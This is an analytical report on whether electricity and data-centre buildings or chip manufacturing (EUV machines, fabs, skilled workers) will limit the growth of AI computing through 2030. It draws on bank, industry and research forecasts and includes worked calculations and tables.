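Morgan Stanley estimated how much power each workaround could supply and how likely it was to succeed. Scenari Economici lists 22 GW from on-site gas turbines and engines (90% likely), 6 GW from fuel cells (90%), and 3 GW from data centres at nuclear plants (70%). Multiplying each amount by its probability and adding the results gives about 27 GW, which reduces the gap from 70 GW to 43 GW. Moving 6 GW of servers to Asia, also 90% likely, reduces it to 38 GW.

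The site also lists 19 GW from converting old telephone exchanges. This is probably a mistranslation, since other accounts of the estimate list former bitcoin mines, which already have large grid connections. Weighted by the 85% chance given, the conversions would supply about 16 GW. The bank's figure for ordinary supply rose by the same amount between June and October, so the bank has probably included the conversions in that figure.

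The bank thinks a shortage of skilled workers will hold back gas power more than a shortage of turbines will. CSIS estimates cited by 李 in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险* suggest that the existing American workforce can install only 10 to 20 GW of gas plants a year, and that the country will need more than 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030. Over three years, the existing workforce could install 30 to 60 GW. Developers would need about 20 GW on site, and SemiAnalysis expects power companies to add a little under 10 GW a year for the grid. Together that is just under 50 GW over the three years, well above the low end of what the workforce could install.

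Morgan Stanley doubts that data centres could use the grid's spare capacity by cutting their demand at peak times. Utilities plan for the worst case, such as a six-day winter storm, and the bank argues that no American law would let a data centre run its diesel generators for that long. But a data centre could instead shut down for those six days, which would cost a 1 GW site $160 million to $210 million in rent, far less than a six-month delay would. The site would still run more than 98% of the time, and many of Meta's AI data centres already aim for only 99%. The bank's objection is much weaker for training than for sites that serve customers who can't tolerate an outage.

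Building data centres abroad helps a little. Morgan Stanley cut its forecast of the American share of the world's computing from 60% to 55%, and its Asian analysts expect 14 GW of demand from American cloud companies to shift to Asia by 2030. Malaysia, Thailand, India and Japan together have about 30 GW of surplus electricity, but their transmission lines can't yet deliver it to large data centres.

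Morgan Stanley's *Powering GenAI* (2024) carries the bank's standard notice that it does, and seeks to do, business with the companies its analysts cover. According to Scenari Economici, the October study discloses that the bank owns more than 1% of nearly every company it recommends, from Nvidia to GE Vernova. Several of these companies stand to gain from a power shortage, since the bank names fuel cell makers, turbine operators and former bitcoin miners as the likely winners.

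The bank's record is better than this might suggest, as its early forecast does not look inflated. In January 2024 it forecast that generative AI would use 224 terawatt-hours in 2027. Gartner now expects AI servers to use 258 terawatt-hours that year, not counting cooling, though its figure also includes AI work that isn't generative.

### TSMC checks the data centres

In October 2026 TSMC told analysts that it had sent teams to American data centres to see how far construction had got and whether the sites had power. 张 reported Wei as saying that the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared. According to ServerNews, TSMC considers power shortages, late buildings, packaging limits and scarce memory when it decides how many plants to build.

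Visiting a data centre site gives better evidence than a cloud company's promise, but a site under construction in 2026 mostly shows whether chips made in 2026 and 2027 will have data centres to run in. A fab that TSMC approves now will reach full output between 2029 and 2031, and most of the data centres for its chips don't exist yet.

An expected power shortage can also limit the supply of chips, because it makes a new fab look riskier. Suppose TSMC believed that American developers would be 70 GW short of power by 2029. At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 70 GW of Nvidia's Rubin chips would take nearly 4 million wafers, the yearly output of 16 fabs the size of the first one planned for Arizona. TSMC would lose only part of those sales, since some chips would go abroad and some of the 70 GW is for ordinary servers, but the risk would be large enough to make it build less capacity. If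 power then arrived sooner than forecast, customers would run short of chips because TSMC had built too little.

TSMC had not cut back by the end of October. It had nearly 20 chip and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). It also said spending from 2026 to 2028 would be much higher than in the previous three years. Wei described the company's planning for 2027 as "prudent", but according to KSAT's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026), he was referring to price-sensitive consumers and rising component costs. In the same call he said AI demand was "still far above our capability today to supply".

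Memory makers may be quicker to cut investment. If a data centre opens late, its owner can use up stored parts before ordering more, so a small delay can cause a large drop in orders. According to CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain*, Morgan Stanley expects this to hurt memory, optical parts and power-management chips most, but expects Nvidia and Broadcom to meet their 2027 forecasts. Memory was also the component AI companies found hardest to get in 2026, so fear of a power shortage could discourage investment where the chip industry most needs it.

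### Announced and working capacity

In April 2026, Epoch AI counted 0.3 GW of capacity at OpenAI's Stargate sites, all of it in Abilene, with six other American sites under construction. That was about 3% of the 9 GW planned by the end of 2029, but the programme is not necessarily late. To meet that target, Stargate would have to double its capacity about every nine months, only slightly faster than the ten-month doubling time of the largest single data centre.

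Abilene shows more clearly where the delays come from. The Information reported that the site was due to reach 1.2 GW by the middle of 2026. It had 0.3 GW in April, so its capacity would have had to quadruple in about three months. Oracle, OpenAI's partner there, had talked of up to 20 buildings, but the Texas grid could supply only eight until utilities built new lines. Lockwood reports in *AI datacenters* that OpenAI and Oracle later gave up six undeveloped buildings on the site, and that Microsoft leased them together with 700 MW of capacity. Microsoft had said in late 2025 that it lacked powered buildings, so the power didn't go unused for long.

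Many other projects won't open when their developers said they would. ServerNews cites a June 2026 report that builders had started work on only half of the American data centres due to open that year. The first phase at Abilene, one of the fastest on record, took 13 months to get power, so a site where work hadn't started by June had almost no chance of opening in 2026. The report counts sites and doesn't show whether the unstarted ones were large or small.

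Forecasters who count buildings had mostly allowed for this. SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add 21 GW in 2026. Goldman Sachs expected 18 GW in a November note, as summarised by the news aggregator Head Topics in *Goldman Sachs Forecasts 52 Gigawatts of US Data Center Power by 2028* (2026). By then, American data centre capacity had grown nearly 30% since the start of the year.

Goldman also said that another 52 GW could open in 2028, The Business Times reported in *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand*. Goldman's forecast is not far from Morgan Stanley's, though it sounds much more optimistic. If additions rise steadily from 18 GW in 2026 to 52 GW in 2028, the three-year total is about 100 GW. According to Head Topics, roughly half of the capacity due in 2028 is not yet under construction. If all of that half slipped, about 75 GW would open, close to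 the 73 GW for which Morgan Stanley expects developers to find power. The banks mostly disagree about whether projects that have not been started will be built on time.

### What money can't simply buy

Permits and local opposition, which new factories can't relieve, also held up sites in 2026.

Project Lighthouse, a 1.3 GW campus for Oracle in Wisconsin, may not get full power until October 2028, or spring 2029 in the worst case, because the approval process for its transmission line has restarted. 李 gives it as an example of a site that could have servers installed but no power to run them. Oracle can pay for the line but can't shorten the hearing by paying more.

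Opponents blocked more than 75 smaller projects, worth $130 billion, in the first months of 2026 over power and water costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. Stargate is supposed to cost $500 billion for a little over 9 GW. At that ratio, $130 billion would buy about 2.3 GW. If the $130 billion leaves out the chips, which make up most of the cost of a site, the blocked projects could amount to several times that capacity. Some developers have probably moved to another county or state, which delays the capacity but doesn't remove it for good.

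Texas matters more than any of these cases. Developers had gone there because it gave permission quickly, but in August 2026 the state paused grid approvals for data centres. Goldman expects Texas and Virginia together to provide 36% of new American capacity in 2028, or about 19 GW, so a long pause in Texas could affect several gigawatts. Sites that generate all their own power should be less exposed, so the very large on-site gas plants that SemiAnalysis has found in Texas plans may become more attractive.

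National politics has moved the same way. In the November midterm elections, Democrats won in Texas and Georgia, both large data centre states. Reuters reported that a divided government could bring more scrutiny of new sites. AI shares fell over worries that the election would slow construction. Morgan Stanley thought the fall was excessive. It estimated that about 5 GW of capacity due in 2028 would open in 2029 instead, and said the large cloud companies were keeping to their spending plans. In October, Goldman expected political opposition to have little near-term effect, but by late November it warned that policy changes after the election could slow the growth.

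| Local or political limit | Capacity affected |
|---|---|
| Oracle's Wisconsin campus | 1.3 GW, delayed to late 2028 or 2029 |
| Projects blocked in early 2026 | about 2.3 GW, or several times more if the $130 billion excludes chips |
| Slower construction after the midterms | about 5 GW, delayed from 2028 to 2029 |
| Rules in Texas and Virginia | up to 19 GW of the additions expected in 2028 |

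The first three rows total about 9 GW on the low estimate, much less than the 38 GW that Morgan Stanley expects developers to lack for other reasons. Refusals of permission had therefore held back less capacity so far than late equipment, full lines and too few workers. This could change, because the two states in the last row could delay more capacity than all the local disputes put together.

Much of the local opposition is about who pays for new power lines and plants. One Virginia county asked its employees to save electricity as data centres pushed up utility rates, according to Tom's Hardware. In Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck*, one of the bank's analysts says utilities must shield households from higher bills because voters care about the cost of living.

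*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the finances of a 100 MW American data centre and estimates that opening a year late costs about $550 million over its life. Scaled up to 1 GW, that is $5.5 billion, so a developer could pay several billion dollars for power lines and still come out ahead if it got power a year sooner. The paper recommends that governments offer faster reviews to developers who pay for grid investment or make tax commitments. Money would then buy time, but only where the government agreed to the exchange, and a county that objects to a site's noise or water use may not.

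### Signs of which limit binds

Nearly everyone who says which input is scarce has something to sell. When power is scarce, buyers want the chips that do the most work per watt, and 李 reports that Morgan Stanley gives Nvidia's GPUs the advantage over custom chips in that case. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Broadcom's Hock Tan have both said that power is harder to arrange than chips or memory. Fuel cell makers also benefit from the view that power is scarce, while cloud companies that want more wafers benefit from the view that chips are. Research firms have products to sell too, such as SemiAnalysis' *Energy Model*. Prices, orders and stocks are better evidence, because companies have to back them with money.

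| Sign | If power or buildings are short | If chips are short |
|---|---|---|
| Stored chips | Stocks grow at the buyers | Buyers install chips as they arrive |
| Rent for older chips | Falls, as owners save their power for newer ones | Stays high |
| Chip deliveries | Buyers postpone or cancel | Buyers ask for more, sooner |
| Price of powered sites | Well above the cost of building them | Close to the cost of building them |

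There is little evidence that chips are being stored. Morgan Stanley wrote in October that Nvidia had confirmed its view that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them", but gave no number of idle chips. But low stocks would not prove that power was plentiful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that developers usually take delivery of chips at the end of construction, so when a building is late, they buy the chips later and few sit in a warehouse. They expect this to change as companies sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates.

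The high H100 rents that Patel reported in March pointed to a shortage of chips. Later evidence is less useful for identifying which input is short. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices, or about $24 billion a year per gigawatt. That is roughly double Patel's figure, but rents have not necessarily doubled, because the two estimates may count a site's power differently. A high rent for chips that already have power only shows that computing is scarce, since the rent would be high whichever input was missing.

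Deliveries had held up as of November. Morgan Stanley warned that customers could postpone or cancel orders, but did not report that any had. In September Broadcom forecast $115 billion of AI revenue for its 2027 financial year, after saying in March that it would be well over $100 billion, and TSMC's large American customers were still asking for more capacity. So far the delays are in buildings. They would take a while to affect the chip makers, because a buyer that ordered early would not want to give up its place in the queue over a few months.

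The price of powered sites is the clearest sign of a power shortage. Bloom Energy's revenue rose 138% year on year to about $1.24 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating margin rose from 1.5% to 18.2%, according to *Bloom Energy-Aktie vorn*, on the German site finanzen.net. Solaris, which runs gas turbines at customers' sites, doubled its revenue and signed a 15-year contract for about 900 MW in October. Four former bitcoin miners have turned to AI data centres, and one, Cipher, has leases with Amazon and Google. According to the newsletter by Waggs, the bank estimates that getting power three years early is worth $13.33 a watt to a developer, or $13.3 billion for a gigawatt. The Carnegie model implies a similar figure for a three-year delay, once later earnings are discounted.

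Strong credit also gets a company power sooner. Morgan Stanley found that a few large, creditworthy companies were getting most of the new connections. It expects the big technology companies and specialist cloud providers to build 94% of the capacity added worldwide in 2026, and worries that smaller developers will be squeezed out. Much of this competition, like the resale of turbines, is over a fixed supply. But Bloom more than doubled its sales within a year, so some of the money is paying for new generating equipment. The amounts of power are still small compared with the gap, with all of Solaris's long-term contracts totalling 3.2 GW.

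## Forecasts to 2030 and after: which limit comes first

Most of the power warnings of late 2026 covered the years to 2028 or 2029, and chipmakers expected chip shortages over the same years. In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that its largest customers thought demand for their chips would exceed supply until at least 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). For 2030, the most detailed case that chips will run short before power is Patel's, from his March interview. He expects the shortage to move down the supply chain and, by 2028 or 2029, reach ASML, the only maker of EUV machines.

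### Counting EUV machines

Patel estimates that the chips for 1 GW of servers using Nvidia's Rubin take 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 wafers of memory. An EUV machine prints one layer of a wafer at a time, which he calls a pass. A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 passes, so the 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes.

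He says a machine prints about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. Over the 8,760 hours of a year it therefore makes about 590,000 passes, which gives

machines per GW a year = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 = 3.4.

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines per GW. He thought chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines and expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That adds up to roughly 700 machines by the end of 2030, enough for 200 GW.

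The 200 GW is a yearly rate. 3.5 machines take a full year to print the wafers for 1 GW, and they can print as many again the next year. So 200 GW is the most that chipmakers could add in 2030 to the chips already running. It counts only the servers' power, and the data centres for those chips would need 240 to 260 GW with cooling and electrical losses.

Money doesn't seem to be holding ASML back. The 3.5 machines needed for 1 GW of computing cost about $1.2 billion, while Patel puts the full cost of that computing at about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its price, computing would cost about 2% more. But each machine contains about 18 mirrors, which Carl Zeiss makes in small numbers, and Patel thinks it has fewer than a thousand specialised workers making them. ASML says its supply chain includes more than 10,000 suppliers. It also builds each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies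 it to the customer and tests it again there, which takes many months.

He also thinks each company in the chain plans for less growth than its customers ask for. Nvidia orders somewhat fewer chips than AI developers want, and the companies that supply the chipmakers expand by even less. If four successive companies each plan for 90% of what their customer asked for, the last builds for only about 66% of the original demand.

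### Varying the inputs

The 200 GW figure depends on four rough inputs: how many machines there are, how fast they run, how many passes it takes to make a gigawatt of chips, and how much machine time goes to AI chips. The table changes one input at a time and uses 275 as the number of machines already installed.

| Change | Chips a year in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Patel's inputs | 200 GW |
| Leave out machines delivered during 2030 (about 610 remain) | about 175 GW |
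| The same, with ASML's July plan and 110 machines in 2029 (about 645) | about 185 GW |
| Every machine prints 50% more wafers an hour | 300 GW |
| AI chips get half of the machine time | 100 GW |

A machine delivered late in 2030 can't produce much that year, so the 200 GW is somewhat high even on Patel's own figures.

ASML has since raised its plans. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to increase that by 30% in 2027, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. Those increases would bring output to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML might reach in 2028 the output Patel expected only by 2030. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company was trying to meet demand without building new clean rooms.

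By October Fouquet was saying that ASML's planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). He was looking for ways to increase supply further, and ASML had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. Patel was probably wrong about how fast ASML could expand, but he was right that its customers would want more machines than it could make.

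The speed of the machines is the least certain input. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) gives a rated speed of about 220 wafers an hour for current machines, nearly three times Patel's 75. Fine patterns need more light than the rating assumes, which slows the machines, so 75 is plausible for the hardest layers. If the average across all layers were 110, half the rated speed, the limit would rise to about 290 GW.

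ASML is also making the machines faster. Their light comes from tin droplets that a laser turns into plasma, and a stronger light source lets them print each layer in less time. ASML's engineers have raised the source from 600 to 1,000 watts in tests, and Evertiq reports that customers could print about 330 wafers an hour on each machine by 2030. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) gives an eventual target of 400 to 500 wafers an hour. Patel mentioned these improvements but left them out for simplicity. Machines already in fabs won't all get the stronger source by 2030, but chipmakers are buying upgrades. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines was about €400 million above its forecast, which Tom's Hardware attributed largely to demand for higher productivity.

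ASML's newer High NA machines, which print finer patterns, are in addition to the 65. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel now uses them for some layers of a processor it sells.

### Ways around an EUV shortage

Dwarkesh Patel objected in the interview that companies had often found ways round an input that people said would stop AI computing from growing, as when they generated power on site because the grid was slow to connect them. He suggested going back to 7-nanometre chips, which chipmakers can print without EUV. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as the B100 of the Blackwell generation. Patel guessed that fabs make about as many 7-nanometre wafers as 3-nanometre ones, and that using the 7-nanometre wafers for AI might add 50 to 100 GW of chips.

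Patel doubted that the old process could come close to the new one in real use, as he did about China's 7-nanometre chips. Chips made on the old process also need more electricity for the same work, but if electricity is as easy to get as Patel believes, that matters less and old fabs are a better substitute than he allows.

Chipmakers could also save EUV time on memory. Judging by Patel's totals, each memory wafer needs only four or five EUV passes, but 1 GW of chips takes so many memory wafers that they account for about 40% of all the passes. Memory makers plan to stack cells vertically in a design called 3D DRAM, which would produce far more memory from each pass. This is unlikely to help much by 2030, because they expect the design around the end of the decade or early in the next and would first have to replace many of the tools in their fabs.

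Another option is to run each chip at higher power. AI chips now draw about 1 watt per square millimetre of silicon, and Patel thinks that doubling the power might give 20% more computing. If chips were scarce, that could be worth the extra electricity. But the same 200 GW of chips would then need 400 GW, so a severe chip shortage could create a power shortage.

### What the count shows about power

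Chips would be the limit in 2030 only if the industry could power more of them than it could make. The 200 GW is higher than most forecasts of new data centres. Ontiveros and colleagues, at Patel's firm, expect the United States to add 84 GW in 2030. Patel says more than 70% of AI data centres are in America, so the world might add about 120 GW. Chipmakers could supply that with 50% to 60% of the world's EUV capacity, depending on whether the forecast includes cooling.

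To get a share that large, AI companies would probably have to take capacity from other products. AI chips used only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2025. Patel said in March that little more capacity could move from phones and computers to AI, but in the same interview he forecast that rising memory prices would cut smartphone sales from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. That drop would free both memory and wafers.

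Fabs may become the limit before EUV machines do. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 GW of chips would take 11 million 3-nanometre wafers a year, about two and a half times the world's leading-edge output at the end of 2025. Patel himself says that clean-room space for the machines is the scarcest input in 2026 and 2027, because memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs.

The count is better evidence against the largest plans for AI. Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, or 52 GW a year. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much, and Musk wants 100 GW a year in space by 2028 or 2029. Together that is more than 250 GW a year. Under most versions of the calculation, chipmakers could not make enough chips for that, however much power the buyers had.

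### Skilled workers

Fabs also need skilled workers, and the world can't train them quickly. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt concluded that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that manufacturing alone could provide more than 1e36 FLOP of cumulative computing by 2034. They still thought a large expansion of today's production was plausible.

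A limit of this kind works through the rate at which the workforce can grow. New engineers learn much of the job from experienced ones inside a working fab, so a company can take on only so many at a time. In its simplest form,

growth in output = (1 + growth in skilled staff) × (1 + growth in output per worker) − 1.

As a hypothetical example, if the number of skilled staff grew 15% a year and output per worker grew 10% a year, wafer output would grow 26.5% a year, or about eightfold in nine years. Higher pay would attract some engineers from other industries, but after they had moved, growth would depend on training new ones.

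The threshold of 1e36 FLOP is very high. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, a training run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 needed about 6 GW for 300 days, or roughly one gigawatt-year for every 4e28 FLOP. If the industry installed Patel's 200 GW at the start of every year from 2030 to 2034, those chips would have run for 3,000 gigawatt-years by the end of 2034 and done about 1.2e32 FLOP. Even with chips ten times as efficient, the total would be about 1e33, a thousandth of the threshold. Unless Negele and colleagues count computing differently, their result rules out only the most extreme forecasts and gives little evidence about whether chips or power will run short by 2030.

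Worker shortages are already affecting plans for particular fabs. In July 2026 The Star's *Chip worker shortfall endangers factory revival* reported a warning from the consulting firm McKinsey and others that a lack of skilled staff could delay new American plants. Only about 3% of American engineering students go into the chip industry, and many of the rest choose software. Worldwide, the industry will need a million more skilled workers by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*. Power projects have a similar problem with electricians, but a chip company needs people who know one particular manufacturing process, many of whom already work for its rivals.

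How much skilled staff matter depends on the size of the expansion. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) roughly estimates that Nvidia needs months to years to arrange an order of about 100,000 wafers with TSMC, while 10 million wafers take three to five years because TSMC has to build fabs and toolmakers have to equip them. A billion wafers would also require years to train more engineers and technicians. The 11 million wafers for 200 GW of chips are close to the 10 million case. By these estimates, fabs and tools limit supply up to 2030, and skilled staff become the main limit only for much larger expansions.

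AI might do some of the engineering. The forum post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that even human-level AI with robots would raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20% to 30% over two or three years. Engineers would still have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail, and ASML would still have to build the EUV machines. The post gives ASML's output as about 65 of these machines a quarter, but ASML makes about that many in a year, which strengthens the argument about machines.

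### Adjustment costs in the GATE model

Economists often represent limits like these as adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding quickly instead of slowly. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, applies these costs to computing capital, such as chips, fabs and data centres, and to other kinds of capital. Users can change how high the costs are.

A simple formula shows how such costs behave. Let g be the growth in the stock of capital in one year, so that g = 1 means the stock doubles. Take a timescale of two years and an exponent n, and let

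extra cost per dollar of new capital = (2 × g)^(n − 1).

Total adjustment costs rise with the square of investment when n = 2, a common assumption for ordinary capital, and with the fourth power when n = 4, which suits an industry that is very hard to expand quickly.

| Growth in one year | Extra cost, n = 2 | Extra cost, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 200% | 800% |
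| 200% | 400% | 6,400% |

The higher exponent makes slow growth cheaper and fast growth far more expensive. If a chip industry with n = 4 doubled its capacity in one year, each dollar of new capacity would cost nine dollars. If it doubled over two years, growing about 41% a year, each dollar would cost about $1.57. The extra year saves more than 80%, so a planner in such a model spreads the expansion out even when AI is extremely profitable. Forecasts with steep adjustment costs therefore show computing growing quickly but steadily.

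The formula fits some parts of the supply chain badly. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 160% in 2024, from 14,500 to 37,500 wafers a month, taking the middle of the estimates. With n = 4, the formula gives an extra cost of about 3,200%, yet TSMC spent only a small part of its budget on packaging. For EUV machines, the formula understates the difficulty of expanding quickly, because it allows any growth rate at some price. TSMC could not have got a new fab in 2026 at any price if it had only ordered it that year.

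*GATE* also can't show whether chips or power come first, because it combines chips, fabs and data centres into one stock. It assumes a single planner who invests in the interest of the whole economy and, in the basic version, knows what the investment will return. TSMC and ASML have to guess, and in recent years they have guessed low, so chip capacity will tend to be built earlier in the model than in reality.

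### The largest training run and the total

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by a large international group of experts, expects that neither energy nor chips will stop the largest training runs from growing before 2030. It says efforts to expand the power supply are probably enough for runs of about 10 GW. It calls the limits on chip production significant but says AI companies can probably overcome them if investment continues. One reason is that a single company may hold 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips, the range Epoch AI used in 2024, so it can enlarge its biggest run by taking a larger share. The report also says a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, or about 2e30 FLOP, is technically possible by 2030. That would be ten times the size the trend predicts.

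Its judgement on chips had barely changed from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which used much of the same wording. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had been less confident, describing the production of data-centre GPUs as a bottleneck and warning that supply chains might not be able to adapt to demand. The two later editions were also describing only the largest models, not everything that customers want to run.

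The largest training run and total computing power can have different limits. A 10 GW run needs sites with enough power and fibre links between them, but it needs only one company's chips. EPRI's projections have the largest run growing from about 0.1 GW to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030, while all AI data centres grow from 10 GW in 2025 to between 60 and 140 GW. The largest run can therefore grow about four times as fast as the total, or more, by taking a larger share of the total, up from about 1%.

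When chips are short overall, inference and smaller projects suffer first. Patel estimated in March 2026 that Anthropic needed about 4 GW more to serve the $60 billion of extra annual revenue he expected over the next ten months, even if its research computing did not grow. He thought Claude had become unreliable because Anthropic was so short of computing. A developer in that position can still train a larger model by giving its customers less computing, so the size of the largest training run doesn't show how short of chips the industry is.

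Power can also limit the largest training run without limiting total AI computing capacity. If no campus could get more than 2 GW and a developer couldn't link its sites, its largest run would stop growing. Other companies could still add inference capacity in smaller buildings around the world.

The largest training run can't keep growing faster than total AI computing. If it reached 16 GW when the total was 60 GW, it would use 27% of it, probably as much as one company could devote to a single run. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total. In EPRI's fastest projection, chip production grows 70% a year, measured in gigawatts. Chips also get about 40% better per watt each year, so total computing would grow about 2.4-fold a year, whereas the largest run has grown fourfold a year until now. The Safety Report's optimism up to 2030 therefore doesn't apply to the 2030s.

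### The record of predictions

In February 2026 Altman said that chips were the constraint but that energy would probably take over by 2027, according to *Chips or energy* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of a technology talk show. The summary paraphrases him and is not entirely reliable, since it also says that TSMC's Arizona fab had not reached volume production in 2025, although it had done so the year before. If the paraphrase is accurate, Altman was right about 2026, when memory and TSMC's wafers were scarce.

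In May, the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute in Washington, also named chip manufacturing as the bottleneck (CNAS, 2026). It cited Wei's remarks about wafers and a Broadcom executive who said TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity.

| Date | Prediction | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner: power will be harder to get than chips | Power and buildings delayed many sites, but chips were still scarce |
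| 2024 | Epoch AI: power probably first, with neither limit stopping the trend before 2030 | Chip output had grown faster than Epoch assumed |
| January 2026 | Musk: quite soon, more chips than companies can turn on | Little evidence of large stocks of idle chips |
| February 2026 | Altman, in TBPN Digest: chips now, energy from 2027 | Right about 2026 |
| March 2026 | Patel: chips until 2030, with ASML the limit from 2028 or 2029 | ASML raised its plans and still expected to fall short |

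Forecasters have been better at identifying the current shortage than at predicting when the next one will start. Since April 2024, prominent people have regularly predicted that power would become the main limit within a year or two. Each time, a lack of power did delay some sites, but chips stayed scarce as well. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a large power shortfall through 2028 is more specific than most earlier forecasts and will be easier to check.

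People disagree even about which limits mattered most in past years. In March 2026 Dwarkesh Patel described CoWoS packaging as the bottleneck of a few years earlier and power as the bottleneck of 2025, but packaging and memory were also short in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at chips or only at power would have drawn the wrong lesson for 2026.

Altman had tried to address the chip shortage much earlier, seeking up to $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Epoch AI recalls that investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. No one could have usefully spent anywhere near that much, but a much smaller increase in fab building that year would have begun to produce wafers in 2026 or 2027, when TSMC was turning customers away.

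### What the wrong limit does to a forecast

A forecast that holds chip production constant can differ widely from one that holds the power supply constant. New chips add to those already running, but once a fixed power supply is fully used, owners can add new chips only by retiring old ones. Suppose 30 GW of AI chips were in use at the end of 2025 and new chips do 40% more computing per watt each year. If chipmakers made 20 GW of chips a year, the world's AI computing would grow about 11-fold by the end of 2030. If instead the power supply stayed at 30 GW, computing would grow at most 5.4-fold, and only if owners replaced every chip with the newest.

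Mixed units can produce the same error. Stanford's teaching calculator shows energy as the bottleneck, but it measures chips by the computing they do and energy by the power available. If each watt does 40% more computing every year, the calculator's 15% annual growth in power supports 61% more computing, which is more than its 45% growth in chips.

Over the next few years, a power shortage would probably set the industry back by months. Morgan Stanley's October estimate implies that American developers could be short 43 GW of the 116 GW they want by the end of 2028, or 37%. If computing capacity grows 70% a year, losing 37% of it would cause a delay of about ten months. That is an upper estimate, because the shortage would affect only new data centres while existing ones kept running.

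The growth rate matters much more over a longer period. The largest training run grows 10,000-fold in under seven years if it grows fourfold a year, compared with about ten and a half years at 2.4-fold. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a sharper slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Its forecast of AI progress also assumes that developers run out of natural text and that current training methods for reasoning don't produce new general abilities. Better algorithms could make up for some of the lost computing, so AI progress may slow less than computing growth does.

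A shortage of fabs also takes longer to correct than a shortage of power. If investors wrongly expect a power shortage and chipmakers build too few fabs, those ordered later need three to five years to reach full output. If investors wrongly expect a chip shortage and order too little power, a developer can still buy engines, fuel cells or a former bitcoin mine, usually sooner, though at a higher price. By October 2026 some of ASML's customers were already asking to order machines for 2030, so part of that year's chip supply will depend on forecasts chipmakers make in 2026 and 2027.
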